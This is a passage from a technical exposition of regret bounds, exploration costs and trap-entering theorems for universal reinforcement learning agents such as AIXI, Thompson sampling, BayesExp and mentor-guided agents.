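It remains to turn discounted differences into a plain sum. Under geometric discounting, gₜ = (1 − γ)xₜ + γgₜ₊₁. Solving for xₜ and adding up gives

Rₘ = g₁ + … + gₘ + γ/(1 − γ) · (g₁ − gₘ₊₁)

The last term is at most 18 for γ = 0.9. Regret is therefore at most the sum of the expected gaps, plus twice the sum of the cₜ, plus a constant.

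For other discount functions, the sum needs weights. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, had used this technique to compare discounted and average reward. From t₀ on,

xₜ₀ + … + xₘ = Σ bₜgₜ − (Γₘ₊₁/γₘ) · gₘ₊₁

where the sum runs from t₀ to m, bₜ = Γₜ/γₜ − Γₜ/γₜ₋₁ for t above t₀, and the first weight is Γₜ₀/γₜ₀. With these weights, each xₜ up to step m counts exactly once. Leike and colleagues derive the bound

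Rₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · Hₘ(ε)

Suppose gₜ is below 0.01 from step 10,000 on. With γ = 0.9, the regret after a million steps is at most about 19,900, or 0.02 per step. With γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the longer horizon raises the bound to about 29,300. As the number of steps m goes to infinity, the regret per step is at most ε in the limit, and ε can be as small as one likes.

### What each discount condition prevents

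If γₜ is zero at every odd step, an agent in a bandit with rewards of 0 and 1 can pull the bad arm at those steps without reducing its value. Its gap is always zero, but its regret is m/2.

Positive weights γₜ do not guarantee sublinear regret. If γₜ is 0.9ᵗ at even steps and 0.9ᵗ/t at odd steps, the same policy still loses half of all possible reward, even though its gap goes to zero. The proof fails here because some of the weights bₜ become negative when γₜ rises, so an upper bound on gₜ no longer limits the sum.

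Smoother oscillations cause trouble too. Hutter considers the weights (2 + cos(π√(2t)))/t², for which the ratio of neighbouring weights tends to 1. A reward sequence consisting of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on has an average of 1/2. But the low weights coincide with the runs of 1s, so its discounted value tends to about 0.34. (Hutter gives 1/2 − 1/π, or 0.18, but the integrals work out to 1/2 − 1/(2π).)

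Condition (c) keeps the horizon from growing too fast. Suppose γₜ = 1/(t · (ln t)²), which makes the horizon grow faster than t, and an agent pulls the bad arm only from step k to step 2k for k = 100, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶, … The steps from 10⁸ to 2 · 10⁸ carry only 3.6% of the weight remaining at step 10⁸, and this share falls towards zero for later runs. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, but at the end of each run it has lost at least half of the reward it could have earned.

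Leike and colleagues believe that the theorem can fail even when the horizon grows in proportion to t, because the agent might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring. But if the agent is optimal in mean, the probability that it loses reward by exploring this way must vanish, and so must the expected loss.

The proof in fact extends to linear growth with a small change. For γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), every weight bₜ is 2 and the identity becomes

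Rₘ = 2(g₁ + … + gₘ) − m · gₘ₊₁

The last term can be large only if gₘ₊₁ is very negative. The rewards of π′ after step m do not affect Rₘ, so we can let π′ switch to the optimal policy at that point. Recoverability then ensures that gₘ₊₁ is at least −2cₘ₊₁, so the last term is at most 2m · cₘ₊₁, which grows more slowly than m. This agrees with Hutter's result that if the discounted value of a single reward sequence converges and the horizon grows at most linearly, the average reward converges to the same number.

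### Low regret without a closing gap

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike and colleagues show this with the earlier bandit example, in which the agent makes bad pulls at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but its gap does not converge to zero.

Under geometric discounting, the identity for Rₘ shows that regret in a recoverable environment is sublinear exactly when the time average of the expected gap goes to zero. Regret can therefore be sublinear despite rare large gaps.

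### Which agents have sublinear regret

The time average of BayesExp's expected gap goes to zero, although BayesExp is not optimal in mean over all computable environments. Its regret is therefore sublinear in every recoverable environment under geometric discounting, given the earlier conditions on its prior and thresholds. Its regret is also sublinear when γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, because the weights bₜ then tend to 1.

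For Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues derive sublinear regret directly from optimality in mean. But the proof of optimality in mean has a gap late in the horizon, and a small change to the earlier button example shows that the gap matters for regret too. In the original example, going right after a draw earns a small bonus in the true environment μ, and going left earns it in ρ. In the last quarter of the horizon, an agent that went left can press a button that gives 1 in μ and 0 in ρ, instead of the usual 1/2. In the changed version, an agent that went right earns 1 at every step of the last quarter in both environments.

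This makes μ recoverable, since an agent that went left can earn the same by pressing the button. In ρ, going left now reduces the reward by 1/2 per step in the last quarter, but those steps are discounted so heavily that the bonus still makes going left optimal. The agent therefore never tests the button, as before, and keeps drawing ρ in a fixed share of cases.

Each time the agent draws ρ, it loses 1/2 per step for a quarter of the horizon. If the weight of ρ settles at 1/2, for example, regret grows like m/16. So Thompson sampling can have linear regret in a recoverable environment if its class contains only these two environments. Like the original example, this one does not settle the case where the class contains all computable environments.

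In their 2017 summary, Leike and colleagues infer from the result for Thompson sampling that every countable class of recoverable environments is *learnable*, meaning that some agent has sublinear regret in every environment in the class. For the two discount functions above, BayesExp supports this conclusion even if Thompson sampling does not.

| Agent | What is known about its gap | Regret in a recoverable environment |
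|---|---|---|
| Inq, bounded horizon | Goes to zero with probability one | Sublinear |
| BayesExp | Time average goes to zero | Sublinear for the two discount functions above |
| Thompson sampling | Expected gap goes to zero at the steps where it draws | Sublinear if the expected gap also closes between draws |
| Optimistic agent, finite deterministic class | Zero from some step on | Sublinear |
| Optimistic agent, finite stochastic class | Goes to zero with probability at least 1 − δ | At most δ per step in the long run |
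| AIQI | Eventually below any number above ε | At most ε per step in the long run |
| Bayes-optimal agent | May never close | Can be linear, as with the untried option |

The table assumes that the discount function meets conditions (a) to (c) and that the other conditions of each agent's theorem hold. These requirements are hard to meet together for Inq, because its proof needs a bounded horizon but recoverability is easiest to satisfy when the horizon grows.

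### The missing rate

The theorem gives no rate for the fall in average regret, because t₀ depends on how fast the agent's gap and cₜ converge, and neither speed is known. No single rate can hold for all recoverable computable environments. The earlier environments that reward the agent for guessing the next bit of a string are recoverable, because a wrong guess does not affect later rewards. Yet for any agent and any m, the agent's regret after m steps is at least m/2 in one of these environments.

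Regret rates do exist for smaller classes of environments. In a bandit with K arms, the worst-case regret of any agent over m steps is at least of order √(Km), and good algorithms come close to this. For ten arms and a million steps, √(Km) is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the maximum reward. For Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, the lower bound is of order √(DSAm), where D is the *diameter*, the worst-case time to get from one state to another. With D = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, this is about 63,000 for a million steps. The diameter takes the place of recoverability here, because it limits how long a repair can take.

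Leike and colleagues also cite a result, closer to their own setting, for a countable set of rules that summarise a history as a state. If the right rule yields a weakly communicating Markov decision process, an agent can achieve regret of order m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

For Thompson sampling, the sharpest recent rate comes from Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent faces N episodes of H steps each and always starts from the same state, so no mistake outlasts its episode. It draws one Markov decision process from the posterior per episode and follows the optimal policy for it. They prove that its regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order

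√(S · A · H³ · N)

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N. No algorithm can do better than this order for the worst prior. Earlier proofs either gave a worse rate or restricted the prior, for example by requiring independent beliefs about different states. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the formula gives about 141,000 out of a possible 10 million units of reward.

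Given the history, the sampled process and the true one have the same distribution. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, and regret comes only from misjudging the value of the policy the agent follows. Data from that policy reduce the error. If the prior covers a countable list of environments, the regret in a particular environment μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the average, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ.

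*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies posterior sampling to an agent that has no model of the environment. Its regret is of order H²√(SAT), which is H times Goo and Hong's rate, where T = HN is the total number of steps. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret in unbounded state spaces, using Gaussian processes, a standard model of smooth unknown functions.

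Partial observability makes regret rates harder to obtain. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) proves a rate of order √(T log T) for an optimistic agent in a single unbroken run of T steps. The agent must already know how its observations depend on the hidden state, and the observations must carry enough information to tell the states apart. Every action must also have a positive probability of leading from any state to any other in one step, which is a far stronger condition than weak communication. The agent also needs a planner that finds the optimal policy for any given model, and this problem is computationally intractable in general.

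For Thompson sampling in the same setting, Russo and colleagues report an earlier regret rate of order T^(2/3). It holds on average over the prior, assuming that the agent's estimates converge to the truth. These results for partially observable processes all assume finitely many hidden states, so they do not cover the environment that rewards the agent for telling prime step numbers from composite ones.

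## What the extra exploration costs by the agent's own prior

By definition, no policy has a higher value in the mixture ξ than the Bayes-optimal one. An agent that explores more can match that value but never beat it. The difference at the first step,

V∗(ξ) − V(π, ξ)

is the price of policy π by the beliefs the agent starts with. It can be close to zero or use up most of the value, depending on the agent, the environment class and the prior.

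### The agents on one example

Suppose again that the safe option is worth 0.5, the unknown option is good with probability 0.05, and γ = 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent always chooses the safe option and has a value of 0.5. The optimistic agent tries the unknown option at the first step and has a value of 0.4775.

For Thompson sampling, suppose that every draw lasts 44 steps and that the agent keeps a sample until those steps are over, even if the evidence has refuted it. (In the published algorithm the draws start shorter and slowly lengthen.) Write g = 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097 for the share of the discount weight that remains after one draw. With probability 0.05 the agent draws the good case and takes the unknown option, which is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 · g/2 = 0.0546. Otherwise it plays safe for 44 steps and draws again. Its value V therefore satisfies

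V = 0.05 · 0.0546 + 0.95 · [(1 − g)/2 + g · V]

which gives V ≈ 0.4775.

BayesExp with εₜ = 1/√t begins its burst at step 13, as before, if it measures information in bits. The available 0.286 bits equal about 0.2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, so an agent measuring in nats would begin the burst at step 26. The choice of unit therefore affects how much expected reward the agent gives up by exploring.

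| Agent | First trial of the unknown option | Units lost if it is bad | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic | Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.4775 |
| Thompson sampling, 44-step draws | After 836 steps on average | 22 | 0.4775 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw every step | After 19 steps on average | 0.5 | 0.492 |
| BayesExp, εₜ = 1/√t | Step 13 | 0.5 to 6.5 | 0.407 to 0.494 |

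BayesExp gets the higher figure if it switches to the better option after the first trial, and the lower figure if it takes the unknown option for all 13 steps of the burst.

The optimistic agent and the Thompson sampler with 44-step draws have the same value by coincidence. The Thompson sampler loses about 20 times as much from a trial as the optimistic agent does, but it has only a 5% chance of making one in the first 44 steps, and discounting makes later losses almost irrelevant. Most of its loss comes from keeping a refuted sample. If it dropped the sample after the first bad reward, its value would be 0.499. This improvement is harder to get in stochastic environments, because the evidence rarely refutes a sample outright.

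Thompson sampling can also explore too little by this standard. If the unknown option is good with probability 0.2, the Bayes-optimal agent tries it immediately and has a value of 0.56. The Thompson sampler has an 80% chance of playing safe for the first 44 steps, and its value is 0.44.

### The same prior without discounting

The ranking in the table depends on γ. Over m undiscounted steps, the optimistic agent's expected reward is 0.025m − 0.475 higher than that of an agent that always plays safe, so it is ahead from step 20 on. This expectation uses the same prior under which the trial was not worthwhile in the table. The Thompson sampler with 44-step draws gets ahead after 30 draws, or 1,320 steps.

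*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* treats discounted reward and undiscounted regret as fundamentally different objectives for this reason. Its example is the *Gittins index*, a number for each arm that depends only on what the agent knows about that arm. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal in a bandit with independent arms and geometric discounting, but this policy's regret can grow linearly.

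For the unknown option, the index is the safe reward λ at which trying the option once is worth exactly as much as playing safe:

λ = p + (1 − p) · γ · λ

With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the index λ is 0.05/0.145, or 0.345. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent never tries the other one. With γ = 0.99, λ is 0.84 and the agent tries the other option at once.

Even an agent that cares about regret can avoid some of Thompson sampling's losses. The same paper compares Thompson sampling with the best policy for an objective based on squared regret. A single step of *policy improvement* closes a substantial part of the gap. In this step, the agent chooses the best current action assuming that it will follow Thompson sampling afterwards.

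### A hundred arms with little to gain

Leike and colleagues construct a class of environments in which Thompson sampling does very badly by its own prior. The class contains n bandits with n + 1 arms each, and the agent considers the bandits equally likely. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. In bandit i, arm i + 1 gives 1 and the remaining arms give 0.

Let n = 100, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Staying with arm 1 has a value of 0.99. Any other arm has a 1% chance of being the best. Even if the agent learned from a failed pull which arm to choose next, the value of first trying another arm would be at most 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.9 = 0.901. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never leaves arm 1, and over 100 steps it earns 1 unit less than it would from the best arm.

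The Thompson sampler never pulls arm 1, because every bandit it can draw has a better arm. If it draws a new sample at every step, it tests a new arm each time until it finds the best one, which is equally likely to happen on any pull from the first to the hundredth. On average it makes (0 + 1 + … + 99)/100 = 49.5 failed pulls and loses 49.5 units. The optimistic agent also tests the arms one by one and has the same average loss.

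To find the discounted value, note that an agent which succeeds on its i-th pull has a value of γⁱ⁻¹. The average over the prior is

(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)/n = (1 − γⁿ)/(n(1 − γ)) ≈ 0.10

This is about a tenth of the Bayes-optimal value. The paper and Leike's thesis instead give the formula 1/(n − γₙ₋₁), which yields about 0.01. That formula is probably a misprint, because the regret of n/2 next to it is based on one step per arm. But if each draw lasts 44 steps, the value does fall to about 0.01, and the agent loses about 98 of the first 100 units.

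The Thompson sampler that redraws at every step loses its 49.5 units once, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.01 at every step. Their total losses are equal after 4,950 steps, and after that the sampler's total is smaller. A Bayes-optimal agent would also search for the best arm if its γ were above about 0.9998.

Thompson sampling looks much better if one counts mistakes instead of lost reward. Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that, in a Bayesian bandit, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many expected mistakes as any other policy. A mistake is any pull of an arm that is not the best, however small the difference. In the class with 100 arms, the Bayes-optimal agent makes 100 mistakes in 100 steps and loses 1 unit of reward in total. The Thompson sampler makes only 49.5 mistakes on average, but loses a whole unit on each.

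In the safe-or-unknown example, Thompson sampling reaches the factor of two. An agent that tries the unknown option at once makes 0.95 expected mistakes, the fewest possible over a long run. A Thompson sampler that redraws at every step plays safe 19 times on average if the option is good and makes one bad trial if it is not, for an expected 0.05 · 19 + 0.95 · 1 = 1.9 mistakes. If it keeps each draw for 44 steps, it makes 83.6 expected mistakes. The theorem covers ordinary bandit sampling, so it does not limit the extra mistakes caused by long commitments.

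Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, propose a variant of Thompson sampling that looks for a good enough action. It is meant for classes like this one, where finding the best action takes far more information than finding a nearly optimal one. If the variant accepts any arm within 0.01 of the best, it can settle on arm 1 immediately, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would need 6.6 bits of information to identify the best arm. Russo and Van Roy show that the advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large. But an agent that settles on arm 1 never closes the gap of 0.01, so it gives up asymptotic optimality.

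### A prior that makes exploration almost free

Leike and colleagues also describe a prior under which Thompson sampling loses almost nothing. It requires the mixture ξ itself to belong to the environment class. The class commonly used for AIXI meets this requirement, since it contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. In the safe-or-unknown example, a designer can add ξ as a third environment, where the first trial of the unknown option succeeds with probability 0.05 and every later trial has the same result as the first.

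Now give ξ a prior weight of 1 − c, for some small c, and multiply all the original weights by c. The new mixture is

(1 − c) · ξ + c · Σ w(ν) · ν = (1 − c) · ξ + c · ξ = ξ

The agent's predictions are the same as before. The posterior weight of ξ after any history h is (1 − c) · ξ(h)/ξ(h) = 1 − c, so no evidence can change it. At each draw, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy with probability 1 − c and acts as an ordinary Thompson sampler with probability c.

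An ordinary draw can cost at most all the value that remains at that point. With 44-step draws, the total expected loss is therefore at most

c · (1 + g + g² + …) = c/(1 − g) ≈ 1.01c

For c = 0.001, that is about 0.001. In the safe-or-unknown example the actual loss is only 0.00002, a thousandth of what it was.

The agent keeps its guarantee because the theorem requires only that every environment have a positive prior weight, and c · w(ν) is still positive. The gap in the proof towards the end of each draw also remains. The rare ordinary draws keep producing evidence, which the Bayes-optimal policy uses. Once a trial shows that the unknown option is good, ξ predicts a reward of 1 from it, and the agent chooses it at nearly every draw.

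The agent learns more slowly. With c = 0.001, the chance of drawing the good case falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. The average wait before the first trial rises from 836 steps to about 880,000, and if the option is good, the agent loses about 440,000 units in that time. The proof requires the forecasts of the likely environments to agree to within a margin proportional to the square of the smallest relevant weight, so multiplying the weights by a thousandth makes the margin a million times smaller.

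A cruder way to get a small expected loss at the first step is to follow the Bayes-optimal policy for 100 steps and then switch to ordinary Thompson sampling, since only 0.003% of the discount weight is left by then. But in the example, the agent would expect at step 101 to lose 0.0225 of its value from there on, just as if it had started with Thompson sampling. With the modified prior, the expected loss stays below about 1.01c at every draw.

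An agent that is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments must lose some expected value under its own prior. A policy with no loss would be Bayes-optimal, and Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in that class. The loss can be arbitrarily small if the agent may take long enough to learn.

### The case for expected reward

Hutter judges a universal agent by its expected reward under a prior that favours simple environments. In 2007, Legg and Hutter based a measure of intelligence on this standard, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. This score equals the policy's value in ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

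Genewein and colleagues still use this standard in 2026. They note that AIXI, unlike an agent with a novelty bonus, explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and they call it natural that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough. They also consider its prior well founded because it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory.

The example with 100 arms supports this view. The Thompson sampler gives up nine tenths of its value to look for an improvement of one percent, although its prior already makes the size of the improvement certain. An asymptotic guarantee does not measure this loss, and it does not distinguish an agent that waits 836 steps before a crucial test from one that waits 880,000. Expected reward under a prior, by contrast, gives every policy a definite score from the first step on.

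### The case for guarantees in every environment

Leike's main objection is that both this score and the measured loss from exploration depend on the prior. Two of the priors in his thesis lead to opposite results.

The first is an *indifference prior*, for an agent that has two actions and counts only rewards before some step m. In the programming language behind this prior, every program begins with m − 1 extra bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse. All patterns of reversals have equal weight, so on average every sequence of actions leads to the same results. Every policy therefore has the same value, and exploring does not lower the agent's expected reward.

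Under a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, any departure from the favoured policy has a value below 0.01. If that policy has a value of 0.5, a single exploratory action lowers the agent's expected value by more than 0.49. Both priors give positive weight to every environment in the class and differ only in how they divide that weight.

Comparisons between agents also depend on the prior. For any fixed prior that AIXI uses, a second prior can put 99% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under this second prior, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. Leike concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior, and rejects Hutter's 2005 expectation that it would prove "universally optimal".

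*Pareto optimality* is one standard that avoids priors. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike shows that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any other policy, there is a history after which they act differently. Some computable environment leads to that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and reward 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

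Asymptotic optimality does separate agents, and it protects them against bad priors. Suppose a Thompson sampler has the dogmatic prior above and uses 44-step draws. It has a 1% chance per draw of picking an environment without the penalty. If the best policies in those environments differ from the favoured one, it breaks away after about 4,400 steps on average and discovers that the penalty does not exist. AIXI with the same prior may follow the favoured policy forever. (If the penalty is real, of course, breaking away is a disaster, which is the subject of the next section.)

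Meulemans and colleagues call AIXI the theoretical gold standard for single agents because its class of environments is so general, but they recommend adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to counter the effects of a bad prior. The random actions that *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds to Self-AIXI serve a similar purpose.

### Can data replace a good prior?

Genewein and colleagues concede part of the objection. They write that the choice of programming language may matter in practice, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in this one. Restricting the class of worlds would require strong further assumptions. They suggest training a predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

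Leike explains that a Bayes-optimal policy can become optimal on a history that a sufficiently thorough explorer has produced, even though that policy would not have produced such a history itself. This follows from a theorem of Hutter's that readers have often misunderstood, because its original statement was unclear about which policy generates the history.

Sharing data can even make exploration worthwhile for a group when, under the same prior, it would lower a single agent's expected value. Suppose three agents face the same unknown option with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. One tries it at the first step and the other two watch. The first agent gives up 0.0225 in expected value. Each of the others gains 0.05 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.0225, because it can switch at the second step if the option is good. The group's net gain is 0.0225.

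An agent on its own still has to decide how far to trust its prior, and in the construction with ξ, that decision is the choice of c. Expected reward is highest when c is as small as possible, while any c above zero is enough for asymptotic optimality, so a designer can't use either standard to choose a value. The choice matters most when the prior is bad. With a dogmatic prior and c = 0.001, the Thompson sampler needs about 4.4 million steps to break away, a thousand times as many as before.

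## Why guaranteed learning means entering traps

A Thompson sampler that departs from the policy favoured by a dogmatic prior finds out whether the threatened penalty exists. If it does, the agent has ruined itself. This problem can also arise without a bad prior. Leike and colleagues warned in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any trap might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues later proved a theorem to this effect in their paper on curiosity.

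### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem is about *events*, such as the agent opening a certain door, winning a game or suffering destruction. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are:

- a situation that a program can recognise from the history and that recurs infinitely often
- a computable plan for a fixed number of steps
- a probability ε above zero, such that carrying out the plan in that situation always has at least this chance of making the event happen

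An event that does not meet this condition *becomes inaccessible*. A robot that passes a cliff every day and could drive over it in three steps has infinitely many opportunities to destroy itself. A permanent fence would make its destruction inaccessible, unless there were other dangers.

The theorem also needs the *No Heaven Assumption* that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, make every event either happen or become inaccessible.

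When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call losing that ability incapacitation. They argue that a real-world agent would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer harm itself, and note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a danger. But they concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

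"Destruction" is deliberately left undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that actions no longer have any effect, or that a particular person, shown the history, would be at least 90% likely to call the agent destroyed. The theorem covers all these definitions because it applies to all events.

### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose a strongly optimal agent controls a robot that earns a reward of 1/2 at each step unless it presses a red button. Each press gives no reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. Suppose the agent stops pressing after nine presses.

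A second environment can be identical to the true one until the tenth press, after which every reward is 1. It is computable if the true one is. The agent never presses again, so its history is the same in both. In the second environment the optimal value is always 1, because one press is enough to reach it, but the agent's value stays near 1/2, which contradicts strong optimality.

The agent therefore has to press a tenth time, then an eleventh by the same argument, and so on for as long as it survives. Its chance of surviving 100 presses is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.004%.

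A randomised agent might press later, which would raise its value in the second environment. But on almost every history where it never presses again, the probability of it ever pressing again tends to zero, so the contradiction remains.

In their *Try Everything Lemma*, Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of any length. If the agent takes the first step of a plan infinitely often, then being one step into the plan is itself a recurring situation, and a reward might follow the second step. So the agent must also take the second step infinitely often, then the third, and so on. The lemma applies to every computable plan and every recurring situation that a program can recognise.

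If a plan has at least a probability ε of causing an event, the chance that N separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. This last step of the published proof does not account for the possibility that the agent abandons a plan when it sees a warning. For example, a red light might come on after the first step whenever the second step would be fatal. But "the red light is on" is also a recurring situation, so if a program can recognise it, the agent eventually has to ignore that warning too.

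### Agents with weaker guarantees

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem requires the dangerous situation to occur *regularly*, meaning that the fraction of steps in which it occurs stays above some positive number. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

Suppose a fatal door opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly optimal agent has to go through it eventually, but a weakly optimal agent with γ = 0.9 can ignore it forever. Staying outside earns 1/2 per step, and as far as the agent knows, the door might lead to a reward of 1 forever. If it did, ignoring the door when the next opening is d steps away would leave the agent's value 0.9ᵈ/2 below optimal. These gaps add up to at most 5 for each opening. The door opens 20 times in the first million steps, so the average gap over those steps is at most 0.0001.

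Cohen and colleagues state no theorem for agents that are optimal only in mean, but their argument can be adapted to a fatal button that is always available. Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of never pressing it. The agent would also have a 10% chance of never pressing it in an otherwise identical environment where the first press brings a reward of 1 forever. If it never pressed the button there, the gap between its value and the optimal value would never close, so the expected gap would not go to zero. An agent that is optimal in mean must therefore press the button with probability one.

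The same holds for the door that opens at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the expected gap must also go to zero at those steps. In this case, optimality in mean is more dangerous than weak optimality. The argument does not cover traps that open at random with ever smaller probability.

The proof that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean has a gap, but this conclusion does not depend on that proof. The agent eventually draws an environment where the next press brings a reward, as with the double move in the earlier counterexample.

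### What the assumptions exclude

The No Heaven Assumption allows the agent to receive maximal rewards infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, an environment that gives 1 at every step except for a single 0 every 45 steps satisfies it, because the value never rises above 0.9991. The assumption excludes only environments in which nearly all the reward within the agent's horizon can become maximal. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the reward scale. If the scale goes up to 1 but the agent can never earn more than 0.9, the assumption holds.

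Designers could create a heaven by giving the agent maximal reward forever and making sure it recognises this. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could then stop exploring, but that this would amount to freezing its policy.

They also state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if a heaven is accessible. This is plausible for BayesExp and Inq, which would press the button for information alone, but less clear for Thompson sampling. If the agent already earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, it can't earn more in any environment, so whether it presses the button may depend on how it chooses between equally good policies.

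A further condition is that the agent treats every computable environment as possible. If its designers exclude all environments in which the red button is worth pressing, the agent can be asymptotically optimal in the remaining environments without ever pressing the button.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long an agent can go before entering a trap. Suppose an agent presses a fatal button at step t with probability 1/(t · ln t). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent is certain to press the button eventually. Yet if it is still alive at step 1,000, it has about a 50% chance of reaching step 1,000,000 and a 25% chance of reaching step 10¹².

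### Is the Bayes-optimal agent safer?

In view of their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI to stop exploring.

But the agent avoids a trap only if its prior gives the danger enough weight. Suppose playing safe earns 0.5 per step, and the agent assigns these probabilities to what an untested button does:

| What the button does | Probability | Value of pressing it |
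|---|---|---|
| Gives a reward of 1 forever | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wastes one step | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Destroys the agent | 0.1 | 0 |

The expected value of pressing is 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.45 = 0.515, so the agent presses. With the chance of a treasure still at 0.2, it would hold back only if it gave the fatal case a probability above 0.133. If the agent's probability for the fatal case is too low, experience cannot correct it in time, because the first direct evidence is the agent's destruction.

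A dogmatic prior could lead an agent into a trap by making it expect ruin from every other course of action. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes AIXI as an agent that may avoid traps or be steered into them, depending on its prior.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In a forum post about the theorem, titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of Hutter's co-authors advises that agents leave all exploration to a person or some other trusted entity. The agent Mentee, from the same paper as the theorem, follows this advice. It normally takes the Bayes-optimal action but sometimes lets a mentor choose. The mentor may be a human or an existing policy that the designers trust, and need not be close to optimal.

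Mentee decides when to ask much as Inq decides when to explore. Let G(m, k) be the information it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. It hands over the current step with probability

Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)}

where η is a positive constant and the sum runs over all lengths m and all k from 0 to m − 1. The information concerns both the environment and the mentor's policy, which Mentee learns by watching.

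If the horizon is bounded and the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy, the probability that Mentee asks the mentor goes to zero with probability one, because Mentee, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. Any shortfall in Mentee's value relative to the mentor's also goes to zero, because Mentee eventually predicts the results of both policies correctly and can choose the better one. Mentee may surpass the mentor, as it did in an experiment covered in the next section.

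The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so an agent already in a trap satisfies it trivially. Second, only the exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee may still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalises badly.

Suppose the mentor in the button example never presses the button. Mentee still expects 0.515 from pressing it, so it does. Its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so it does not take the mentor's restraint as evidence of danger.

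### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness with an agent that is cautious when it exploits. The agent ranks environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. With β = 0.95, the agent in the button example has to include the fatal case. Pressing then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses the safe action.

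Such an agent would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates what the modeled mentor would earn in that environment. It asks the real mentor for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. For example, if the modeled mentor would earn 1, the worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 25%.

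Like Mentee, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks with vanishing probability. It also has a safety guarantee. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and c is the ratio of the prior weight of μ_E to w(μ), where μ_E is an environment that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. The bound arises because both environments make the same predictions until E happens, so the weight of μ_E stays at c times the weight of μ. If β is high enough, the agent always considers μ_E. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either chooses another action or asks the mentor.

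The weight of μ can fall over time, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. With w(μ) = 0.05 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee therefore requires β = 0.999995. If describing the true environment takes 1,000 bits, 1 − β must be below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act at first, so that the posterior weight of μ can rise before the agent takes over.

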